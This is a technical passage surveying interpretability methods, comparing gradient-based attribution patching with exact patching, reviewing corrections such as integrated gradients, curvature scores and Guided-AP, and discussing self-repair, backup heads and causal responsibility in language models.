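Gradient estimates can rank heads well even when they have large errors in the size of the effects. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the estimates had an error of 52%, but their ranking of heads had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.72 with the ranking from exact patching, the highest that Zhang and Wang report. The lowest was 0.35, for Pythia-410M. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the top 20 heads by gradient estimate included 95% of the top 20 by exact patching. On greater-than, the two methods shared only 70% of their top five.

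The accuracy of the gradient estimate depends heavily on how large a part of the model the experimenter replaces. Nanda compared estimated and exact effects on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs of heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of most layers, but poorly for the residual stream as a whole and for the first MLP layer.

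Layer norm explains much of the trouble with the residual stream. It rescales the stream to a fixed length, so changing the stream's length without changing its direction has no effect on the result. Suppose the stream is the vector (1, 0), the patch replaces it with (0, 1), and layer norm rescales everything to length 1. Let the metric be the first coordinate minus the second. The patch changes the metric from 1 to −1. But the gradient with respect to the first coordinate is zero, because a small change there only changes the original vector's length. The gradient estimate therefore includes only the gain in the second coordinate. It gives (1, 1) as the normalized result, so the metric falls from 1 to 0, half the exact change. Treating the rescaling factor as a constant, one of several modified gradient rules, gives the right answer here. A single head causes less trouble because its output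 is usually a small part of the stream and nearly at right angles to the rest.

Nanda's explanation for the first MLP is that GPT-2 small uses it as an extension of the embedding. The embedding has only about 50,000 possible values, one for each token, and the points between two values needn't represent anything later layers can use, so there is little reason to expect the metric to change steadily from one value to the other.

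Whole MLP layers have caused problems in larger models too. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient estimates with exact patching in eight models on 100 IOI pairs with swapped names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was only 0.006. The paper's own method, which changes the rules for the backward pass, raised it to 0.956 while also using three passes, so the failure came from the slopes and not from storing too little information about the two runs. A single layer with a large and badly estimated effect can ruin a correlation of this kind. The first MLP is an obvious candidate, though GPT-2 Large may differ from GPT-2 small.

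Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the metric as a function of the neuron's input. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large in the three model families they examined, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). The estimate for a neuron can therefore be badly wrong even on a nearly straight part of its activation function, because later layers are nonlinear. In Pythia-410M on IOI, their warning score for unreliable estimates was highest in layers 11 to 15, where most of the circuit's computation takes place.

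They conclude that local repairs, such as those of Kramár and colleagues, are incomplete. They are probably right, but they left AtP\* out of their experiments because it divides the model into different parts. Their comparison for neurons is also weak evidence about queries and keys, where the nearest nonlinearity, the softmax, can clearly matter a lot.

These errors are systematic, so averaging over more prompts would not remove them. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) illustrates on GPT-2 that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is consistent across prompts of the same task. Cancellation is a partial exception, since it depends more on the particular prompts.

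### Two robot-control models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) shows how much reliability can vary between models that do the same job. Wulff and Cangelosi examined GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They drew 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten household-style tasks and corrupted the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with more general terms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that weren't in the scene, and deleting the instruction.

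Wulff and Cangelosi studied denoising patches to the attention output of each layer in the part of the model that generates movements. The metric was the squared error between the predicted movement and the one in the demonstration, so restoring a useful part of the instruction should lower the error. They estimated the patches' effects from gradients for all layers and measured them exactly for a selection.

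| Model | Correlation of estimated and exact effects | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

An analyst could have relied on the gradients alone for GR00T N1.7, but they were nearly useless for π0.5, where they had the wrong sign for reversed directions. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, restoring the right direction was estimated to increase the error very slightly, by 0.0002 to 0.0013. Exact patching showed a clear improvement, with changes in the error of about −0.05 to −0.35.

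Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers after a patch, and that reversed directions may push π0.5 past a threshold or out of a saturated region. They tested neither idea. Depth alone can't explain the difference between the models, because the estimates are excellent for the movement generator of GR00T N1.7, which has 32 layers.

The squared-error metric can't explain the wrong signs either. If the predicted movement were a linear function of the patched activation, the squared error would be a convex function of it, and a convex function never falls below its tangent lines. The exact change would therefore never be lower than the gradient estimate. In π0.5, the exact changes were far below the estimates, so the curvature responsible must come from the layers between the patch and the output. The correlations remained low even when Wulff and Cangelosi left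 out the reversed directions, so those directions are only part of the problem.

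## Finding and correcting wrong gradient estimates

The gradients for π0.5 were nearly useless, but Wulff and Cangelosi could only find this out by patching some of its layers exactly. Anyone who uses attribution patching on a new model has the same problem. Several methods can find and repair bad estimates without patching every component. They differ greatly in how much compute they need, and the simplest often gives the most benefit for the compute it uses.

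### Measuring the top of the ranking

The simplest check is to patch components exactly, from the top of the ranking down, and replace each estimate with the exact effect. Kramár and colleagues call this verification, and they assumed it when they compared methods.

Verification can still miss underestimated components lower in the ranking. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for example, an analyst who verified only the top 20 heads would have missed head 4.11, which ranks 27th by gradient estimate.

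If there are few components, the analyst can patch each one instead of estimating its effect. Kramár and colleagues suggest doing this for whole layers, where they also have less confidence in gradients. A model with 32 layers needs only 32 patched runs per prompt pair.

### Bounding what the ranking missed

After verifying the top of the list, the analyst still doesn't know how large an effect might be hidden in the rest. Kramár and colleagues estimate this by patching random subsets:

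1. Put each remaining component in a subset with a small probability p, such as 1% or 3%.
2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat with many random subsets, drawing a new prompt pair each time if there are several.
4. For each component, take the average change for subsets that contain it and subtract the average change for subsets that don't.

If the components' effects are additive, the other components contribute equally to both averages, so the difference between the averages is an unbiased estimate of the effect of removing the component. The same runs can be used to estimate every component's effect, however many there are.

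Suppose an analyst patches 10,000 random subsets, including each component with probability p = 3%, so each component is in about 300 of them. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 across subsets, the measured difference for one component has a standard error of about 0.006. If that difference is 0.002, the analyst can be 99% confident that the component's removal effect is below about 0.016. The highest such bound among the remaining components is the bound for all of them. Halving the standard error takes four times as many subsets.

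Kramár and colleagues tried this on Pythia-12B after setting aside the 1,024 components that AtP\* ranked highest. In one case AtP\* had missed a large effect, and the bound fell to the size of that effect fairly early. In another it had missed no large effect, and the bound kept falling as they added samples. The method is especially efficient with many prompt pairs, because verification has to patch each component on every pair, while each random subset needs only one pair.

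The calculation assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed, which Kramár and colleagues found to be mostly true on inspection. It also assumes that the components' effects are additive. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. One interaction hardly matters at p = 1%, but thousands of small interactions in the same direction could matter.

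Even a correct bound covers only the removal of one component at a time. In the "either suffices" network, removing one part leaves the output unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 1. At p = 3%, the expected difference for each part is only 0.03, because the two parts are rarely in the same subset. The analyst would correctly conclude that removing either part alone has little effect, but would not learn that the output depends on having at least one of them.

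### A warning score based on curvature

Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that needs no patching. It divides the second-order term of the Taylor formula by the gradient estimate:

R = |½ dᵀHd| / |∇F · d|.

A score of 0.1 means that the second-order term would change the estimate by 10%. With a score near 1, it could double the estimate or cancel it. If the higher-order terms are small, R is close to the actual error as a fraction of the estimate. More exactly, let

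α = L‖d‖³ / (3|dᵀHd|),

where L again bounds how fast H can change along the path. The fractional error then lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R. In practice nobody knows L. When Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points on each path, the resulting bound on the higher-order terms held for 82% of the cases in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

The score detects the error in one of the small networks from earlier but misses it in another. For the saturated sigmoid, R is 4.9, which clearly indicates that the estimate is far too small. For the late backup network, R is zero even though the estimate is five times too large, because the score can't detect a bend that begins further along the path.

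Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could detect bad estimates, meaning those with errors above 50%, on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. 40% of the estimates scored above a threshold of 0.3. These included 89% of the bad estimates (the recall), but only 36% of the estimates above the threshold were bad (the precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, but only about 3% of those below the threshold, so a low score is fairly reassuring.

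Many of the mistakes involve components whose activations barely change. Across all components in the Pythia-410M test, a bad estimate had a higher score than a good one 70% of the time. In every model tested this way, the figure was above 97% within each of the top three quartiles of components, ranked by how much their activations changed.

The threshold doesn't carry over well between experiments. In another test on Pythia-410M, only 7% of components scored above 0.3, and correcting them reduced the median error by just 10%. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting only the heads that scored above 0.1 achieved 97% of the benefit of correcting all heads, with 28% of the compute. An analyst would need some exact measurements from their own model to choose a threshold.

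### What the score costs to compute

The score requires only the Hessian-vector product Hd, not the full matrix H, which has nearly 590,000 entries for a head output of 768 numbers. To get Hd, the analyst runs backpropagation to find the gradient, takes the gradient's dot product with d, and runs backpropagation again on the result. The dot product of Hd with d is then dᵀHd.

Zhang and Wang describe getting the second-order terms for all components from a single product, with every activation changing at once. This takes a little under three times as long as plain attribution patching. But the part of the product that belongs to component i is

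½ dᵢᵀ(Hd)ᵢ = ½ dᵢᵀHᵢᵢdᵢ + ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ dᵢᵀHᵢⱼdⱼ.

Only the first term on the right concerns removing component i alone. The sum contains its interactions with all the other components. In the "both needed" network, the gradient estimate of −1 for each part is exactly right. The first term is 0 and the interaction term is ½, so correcting with the shared product would wrongly change both estimates to −½.

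Avoiding this takes a separate Hessian-vector product for each component, which is slower than patching the component exactly, so an analyst has little reason to calculate reliability scores this way. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a later paper by the same two researchers and Minxing Zheng, reports that one Hessian-vector product on Qwen3-8B took as long as about 15 exact measurements run in batches.

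### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

The same second-order term can also correct the gradient estimate. This works well if d is small, but for a large change it can overshoot badly. In the sigmoid network, on a prompt where a is 0.7, removal lowers the output by 0.87, and the gradient estimate is fairly close at 0.73. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 2.69, although the output can never exceed 1. This happens because the curve is getting steeper at the starting point, and the second-order term extends that steepening over the whole change.

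Zhang and Wang deal with this by splitting the change into K equal steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at the start of each. With aₖ = a + kd/K, the estimate is

Σₖ [∇F(aₖ) · d/K + dᵀH(aₖ)d/(2K²)], for k from 0 to K − 1.

The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of K. In the sigmoid example, five steps give 0.90.

The alternative, integrated gradients (the path average described earlier), does not require computing curvature. To estimate the effect of removing one head, the analyst moves only that head's activation along the path.

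Zhang and Wang compared these methods on 14 combinations of model and task. The table shows percentage errors for the five most important heads, measured as before. Integrated gradients used ten points. GIM, which changes the gradient itself, comes up again below.

| Task | Model | Gradient estimate | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 55 |
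| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22 | 47 | 18 | 17 | 34 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 26 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 8 | 4 | n/a | 31 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 44 | 34 | 23 | 33 | 41 |
| Greater-than | Pythia-410M | 36 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 40 |
| Greater-than | Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 1 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 8 | 7 | n/a | 21 |
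| Factual recall | Pythia-410M | 69 | 66 | 64 | 64 | 75 |
| Factual recall | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 36 | 32 | 32 | 63 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-2B | 52 | 43 | 41 | 41 | 78 |
| Factual recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 51 | 49 | n/a | 71 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-9B | 61 | 57 | 57 | n/a | 90 |

A single step helped in 13 of the 14 cases. In the other, IOI in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, which Zhang and Wang attribute to an unusually large change in activation. Five steps brought the error down to 18%.

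The five-step method and integrated gradients with ten points each take ten backward passes per head. They tied in seven of nine direct comparisons, and the five-step method did better in the other two by less than half a percentage point.

Head 4.11 has an exact effect of 0.765 but a gradient estimate of only 0.174, with a reliability score of 1.32. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404, which is still only about half the exact effect but moves the head from 27th place to 12th. Applying one-step corrections to all heads raised the overlap with the exact top 20 from 95% to 100%. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, five steps raised the top-five overlap from 70% to 83%.

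The paper's text states that one step cuts the error for the top five heads by 72% to 90%, but in most rows of its table the reduction is between 4% and 62%. The higher figures match the reductions in median error across all heads, most of which have little effect on the task. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the median error fell from 5.1% to 1.3%.

As with the reliability score, exact patching is hard to beat. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so integrated gradients with ten points per head take 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, about 30 times the compute of patching each head exactly. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible at this size, at about 25 GPU-days per task, but they had to patch the same heads exactly to calculate the errors in the table.

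### A free correction for neurons

For MLP neurons, using the gradient at the neuron's output instead of its input removes most of the error without extra computation. Replacing either activation has the same effect on the rest of the model, but in Pythia-2.8B the median error of the gradient estimate was 35% for inputs and 6% for outputs. One second-order step reduced the error for inputs only to 16%. Kramár and colleagues therefore use outputs.

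This result also counts against Zhang and Wang's view that most of the error comes from later layers. Let z be a neuron's input, f its activation function and G the metric as a function of its output. By the chain rule, the curvature of the metric with respect to z is

G″(f(z)) f′(z)² + G′(f(z)) f″(z).

Zhang and Wang found a near-zero correlation between this total and f″(z) alone. However, the formula multiplies f″(z) by G′, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so the correlation could be close to zero even if G were perfectly straight. The small errors for neuron outputs suggest that G is nearly straight for most neurons, and that their own activation functions cause most of the error. By contrast, an attention head's output goes directly into the residual stream, so any error in its estimate must come from the computation that follows.

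### Errors that more steps don't remove

In the table's factual recall results, integrated gradients leave errors of 32% to 64%, even though they should converge to the exact effect. Zhang and Wang don't explain the discrepancy.

Ten points seem to be enough for integrated gradients to converge. The five-step method evaluates the model at different points and uses curvature, yet on factual recall its error is always within half a percentage point of that of integrated gradients. Two methods that were far from converging would be unlikely to match so closely. Using more points also didn't reduce the error on IOI in Pythia-410M, which was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35.

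More likely, both methods have converged, but to something other than the effect they are compared with. This could happen if the estimates and that effect were calculated with different replacement activations or token positions, or if low numerical precision distorted one of the calculations. In factual prompts, a random token replaces a word, so drawing a new token for each calculation would be enough to cause a mismatch. IOI prompts use a fixed swap of names, and most of their errors fall to a few percent. But greater-than prompts also use random tokens, and their error falls to 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, so redrawing tokens can't fully explain the errors.

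The integral of the gradient along the path must equal the metric at the end minus the metric at the start, so a simple test is to compare that difference with the measured effect. If they don't match, adding more points can't fix the estimate. Until someone runs this test, the factual recall results are poor evidence about the limits of gradient methods.

As McCann warned in May 2026, a close match with ablation isn't independent evidence that an explanation of the model is right, because the match follows from the identity. McCann ran a test that could fail, using integrated gradients from one small network to predict the effects of ablation in others trained separately on the same task, after aligning their weights. The correlations were only between 0.52 and 0.69.

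### Learning the errors from a few measurements

An exact measurement gives a component's true effect, and therefore the error in its gradient estimate. Guided-AP, the method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), uses these errors to correct other estimates. It has one version for single prompts and another for many prompts of the same task.

On a single prompt, Guided-AP relies on the tendency of many components' errors to have the same sign. For a layer of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons, it works as follows:

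1. Sort the neurons by the size of their gradient estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw 64 neurons evenly from the groups.
2. Measure the 64 effects exactly and find the median error of their estimates.
3. Measure the 192 neurons with the largest estimates among the rest.
4. Add the median error to the estimates of all the neurons not yet measured.

This lowered the average error by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement, compared with spending the same time verifying the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, which has 25,600 neurons per layer, the reductions were 14% to 18%.

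The sample of 64 has to be representative. Taking the median error from the highest-ranked neurons instead raised the average error in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on IOI and subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-9B.

These gains are small in absolute terms. In a test on 30 of the Gemma prompts per task, the errors of the uncorrected estimates added up to only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total size of the effects. Guided-AP reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Verification alone found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction mainly improves the estimates for the many neurons with small effects.

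The same test directly compared verification with second-order corrections. Correcting 256 neurons with one step each took about 19 seconds per layer, while verification took 1.3 to 2.6 seconds and left less error. The multi-step correction of 256 neurons took over two minutes, longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly.

The version for many prompts assumes that each head's estimate is wrong in a similar way throughout a task. The researchers made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, averaged the errors for each head, and added these averages to the head's mean estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this correction reduced the error in the mean effects by 75% in one model and 79% in another, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Estimating the means directly from the 1,600 measured effects gave errors 6 to 15 times as large as those left after the correction.

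The correction gave no clear gain on subject–verb agreement, and it increased the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. Guided-AP measures each head on the prompts where that head's estimate is largest. The errors on those prompts may not be typical, so the resulting correction can fail to meet this condition. An analyst should therefore test the learned corrections on some exact measurements that weren't used to calculate them.

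Where the correction helped, its benefit was also projected to outweigh the work of taking the measurements only after between about 500 and 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, verifying the largest estimates was better in every case.

Past errors can also help decide which heads to measure on a new prompt, but the choice has to be based on the typical size of a head's errors, ignoring their sign, rather than on their average. A head whose estimate is much too high on half the prompts and much too low on the others has an average error near zero, yet it needs measuring more than most. Choosing heads this way became worthwhile only after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts, with a limit of 16 measurements per prompt.

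### Accurate estimates and faithful circuits

Other methods change how the slopes are calculated. Their main purpose is usually to find a circuit, not to accurately estimate the effect of removing each component.

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Averages the slopes at several points while all the activations move together from one prompt's values to the other's |
| EAP-GP | Replaces the straight path with one that follows differences between gradients, to avoid saturated regions |
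| RelP | Replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next |
| GIM | Changes the backward pass through the softmax, where a shift of attention between positions can make a component's effect look too small |

The "either suffices" network shows how accurate estimates of removal effects can lead to an unfaithful circuit. Each part has a removal effect of exactly 0, so an analyst who selects components by their exact effects will leave both out, and the resulting circuit will produce nothing. Moving both activations together gives each part a score of 0.5, which is wrong as an estimate of the removal effect but leads the analyst to include the parts that the output depends on.

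EAP-IG is also practical for large models because it changes all components at once. Using ten points takes ten forward and backward passes in total, regardless of the number of components. But changing them together means each score includes interactions with other components, as it does with a shared Hessian-vector product.

Zhang and Wang used the *MIB* benchmark to test circuits on six combinations of model and task. EAP-IG recovered more of the behaviour than plain gradient estimates in all six, although it doesn't estimate isolated effects. Applying the five-step correction to each connection separately recovered even more in five of the six, and in those five its circuits also reproduced the full model most closely of the three methods. More accurate estimates therefore often lead to better circuits.

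The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where the recovery score was 1.28 for plain gradient estimates, 2.15 for the five-step correction and 3.29 for EAP-IG. A score of 3.29 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' margin in favor of the right name was more than three times the full model's. When the aim was to match the full model, plain gradient estimates did best.

Whether GIM improves on the plain gradient estimate depends on how accuracy is measured. Zhang and Wang tested it in 13 of the cases in the table, and in 12 of them it was significantly less accurate than the plain estimate for the five most important heads. But in a smaller test on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, it reduced the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

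That test also included AtP\*, which reduced the median error to 2.9%. The comparison may be unfair to AtP\*, however, because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version, and their description of GradDrop doesn't match Kramár and colleagues' procedure of blocking the gradient through one layer at a time.

A circuit can depend more on the attribution method than on the task. Li and Subramani scored the heads and MLPs of five language models with both EAP-IG and RelP. On the same example, the two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined members, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%.

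## When other components make up for a removal

Even an exact removal effect can understate how much a component contributes to the output. After a removal, the outputs of later components change, and these changes can make up for part of what was removed. Researchers call this self-repair. In the late backup network, for example, one component supplies the entire output of 1, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.2.

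### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three known name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had three unrelated names. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching search with the three heads still removed and found other heads that now affected the logits directly. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers.

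The backups behave in different ways. Four resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first mention of the subject, and one copies the second mention.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal on their own prompts. The logit difference fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups were already contributing before the removal, and their combined direct contribution about tripled afterwards, from 0.57 to 1.68.

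Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout during training, which encourages redundancy.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model whose training used no dropout, a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For every attention layer and MLP layer, they compared two effects on the logit of the model's top answer:

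- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit. They calculated it by applying the unembedding matrix to that output, with the final normalisation held fixed.
- The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer's output on another prompt replaces its real output and all later layers recompute. They used replacements from 15 other prompts.

The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers, and the two were poorly correlated except in late layers. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because a removal should also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output.

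To find out why, they recalculated the direct effects of all later layers after each removal. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less.

Adding up these changes gives the total compensation for a removal. For layers in the middle of the model, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. The removed direct effect predicted compensation best at attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance across prompts. Almost all the compensation for layer 23 came from MLPs that lowered the logit less than before the removal, rather than from other attention layers replacing its contribution.

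McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout could still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2 small.

### Measuring the repair of a single head

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) therefore removed single heads on ordinary text from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. They tested Pythia and GPT-2 models on a million tokens, and other models, including Llama-7B, on fewer. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured the logit of the correct next token relative to the average logit.

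They define

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect,

where Δlogit is the change in the logit after the removal and Δdirect is the change in the head's own direct contribution. An output from unrelated text usually contributes almost nothing to the correct token, so Δdirect is roughly the head's original contribution with a minus sign.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Then

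self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3,

so changes after the head made up 60% of the loss. An analyst who saw only the removal effect would credit the head with 0.2.

The formula counts every later change, whatever its cause. In the earlier example of cancellation between paths, removing the component took away a direct contribution of 10 but lowered the metric by only 1. The formula gives a self-repair of 9, even though no other component took over its role. Self-repair can also be negative when later components depend on the removed head and work worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Repair and breakage can occur together and offset each other, so a value near zero doesn't rule out either.

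The formula also gives little information about heads that act mainly through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. Rushing and Nanda call this a major limitation of their work.

They found self-repair in many late-layer heads in every model family they tested. It was incomplete on average, so removing a helpful head still usually did some damage. It also varied greatly from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the head's direct contribution to a token was not clearly related to the damage from removing it.

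Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair does limited harm to circuit discovery. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they should stay near the top of the ranking even if repair hides much of their effect. This is reasonable on average, but some of the best-known heads are exceptions. For example, name mover 9.6 ranked near the bottom under noising on IOI.

### Rescaling, weaker suppression and less erasure

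The first mechanism is the final layer norm. In Pythia-1B, attention and MLPs run in parallel, so only the final layer norm comes after the last layer's attention heads. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for these heads.

Layer norm divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Components often push the stream in similar directions, so removing one tends to shorten it. The new divisor S′ is then smaller than S, which scales up everything that remains. If nothing else changes,

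Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect.

Suppose the correct token's logit in the last example was 10 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Normalisation accounts for 0.19 of the self-repair, and the other 0.11 must come from later heads or MLPs. A small rescaling matters because it applies to the whole logit, which is much larger than one head's contribution.

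Rushing and Nanda measured the rescaling for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. Replacing the head's output with one from unrelated text shrank the divisor on 91% of these tokens. Replacing it with an average shrank the divisor on 99%, and replacing it with zero did so on all of them.

They estimate that, across models, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% to stop extreme ratios from dominating the average. They also sometimes describe it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

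*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) identified the second mechanism in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love". Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends to the first "love" and lowers the token's logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. It also explains the negative name movers better than the earlier speculation about hedging. Suppressing copies improves the model's predictions overall, but it lowers the logit of the right answer in IOI because that answer is a copy of an earlier name.

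Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured this effect by comparing each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the removal (x) and after it (y). A head's share of the repair is its y − x divided by the sum of y − x over all the later heads. The two negative name movers together accounted for 39%. Unlike the negative heads, which only suppress the right name less, the backup heads start promoting it.

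Like the negative heads, a neuron may partly cancel an earlier component's effect on a logit. Removing that component also stops the cancellation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

They found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, for instance, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, and the one that contributed most made up for at least 10% of the loss of head 30.8 on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and many others changed slightly in directions that largely cancelled out. Adding up only the largest helpful changes can therefore give more than the total repair.

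None of these three mechanisms involves a spare component. McGrath and colleagues use two simple functions to show the difference. Let x be a component's contribution, equal to u in the intact network and 0 after removal, and let the output be x + f, where f is the contribution of later parts. If f = −x, the output is 0 before and after removal, because a later part always cancels the component's contribution. If f is 0 before removal and u after it, the output is u both times, because another part takes over. Removal has zero effect under both functions, so only the later parts' contributions can show whether the output ever depended on the component's contribution.

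It is unclear why networks have backup heads. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness even without dropout. Rushing and Nanda suggest that layers gradually improve a guess at the answer, and that several heads can do the same task if an earlier one hasn't already done it. They support this with an experiment in which they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backups started moving names. However, they also observed informally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have backups.

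### Two causes for one effect

Philosophers have long known that removal tests can miss causes. On the counterfactual view, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this view and its problems, and illustrates two of those problems with a standard example.

Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock is enough to break it. If both rocks hit at the same moment, the test implies that neither throw caused the break, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway. This is overdetermination, and the "either suffices" network has the same structure. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw clearly breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is preemption, and Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples of it.

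In preemption, ablation detects the first cause only if the standby replaces it incompletely, as the backup name movers do. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock still breaks the bottle, so the test misses her throw as well as his. Mueller is therefore too optimistic about the first cause in saying that ablation would find it and miss the standby until the first cause was gone.

Mueller argues that removing components one at a time can still miss causes, even though a logit can fall slightly while a bottle either breaks or doesn't. The partial effect may be very small, and researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, which makes the test yes-or-no again. Accepting a few missed components to keep the search manageable is also risky. Networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missed components would not be a random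 sample.

The evidence for overdetermination in language models is weaker than the evidence for preemption. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each makes a measurable contribution. Chen and colleagues have since identified OR connections in GPT-2 small, which come close to such a demonstration, but the model is small.

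### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, keep the counterfactual test but allow other changes first. Something counts as a cause if the outcome would depend on it in some altered situation, subject to conditions that exclude mere standbys. Its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. Something that isn't a cause gets 0.

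| Case | Other changes needed (k) | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| A voter for the winner, 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| A voter for the winner, 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| A part of the "both needed" network | 0 | 1 |
| A part of the "either suffices" network | 1 | 1/2 |

In the 11–0 election, the result depends on one person's vote only after five others change theirs. In the "either suffices" network, the output depends on one part only after the other is removed. Unlike single removals, this score counts redundant parts as relevant.

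If Suzy's rock arrives first, her responsibility is 1/2, because the outcome would depend on her throw if Billy didn't throw. Billy's responsibility is 0. The outcome would depend on his throw if Suzy didn't throw, but the definition also requires that the bottle still shatter when intermediate events keep their actual values. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, so with that held fixed and Suzy's throw removed, the bottle would stay intact. A description that left out which rock hit would give both of them 1/2.

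McGrath and colleagues suggest that this approach to causation could help decide whether to credit the component that normally performs the task or the one that would replace it. A completely dormant backup would score 0, and the component it could fully replace would score 1/2. But real backup heads are harder to classify because they contribute 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. The analyst also has to choose a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", and a different threshold can change k.

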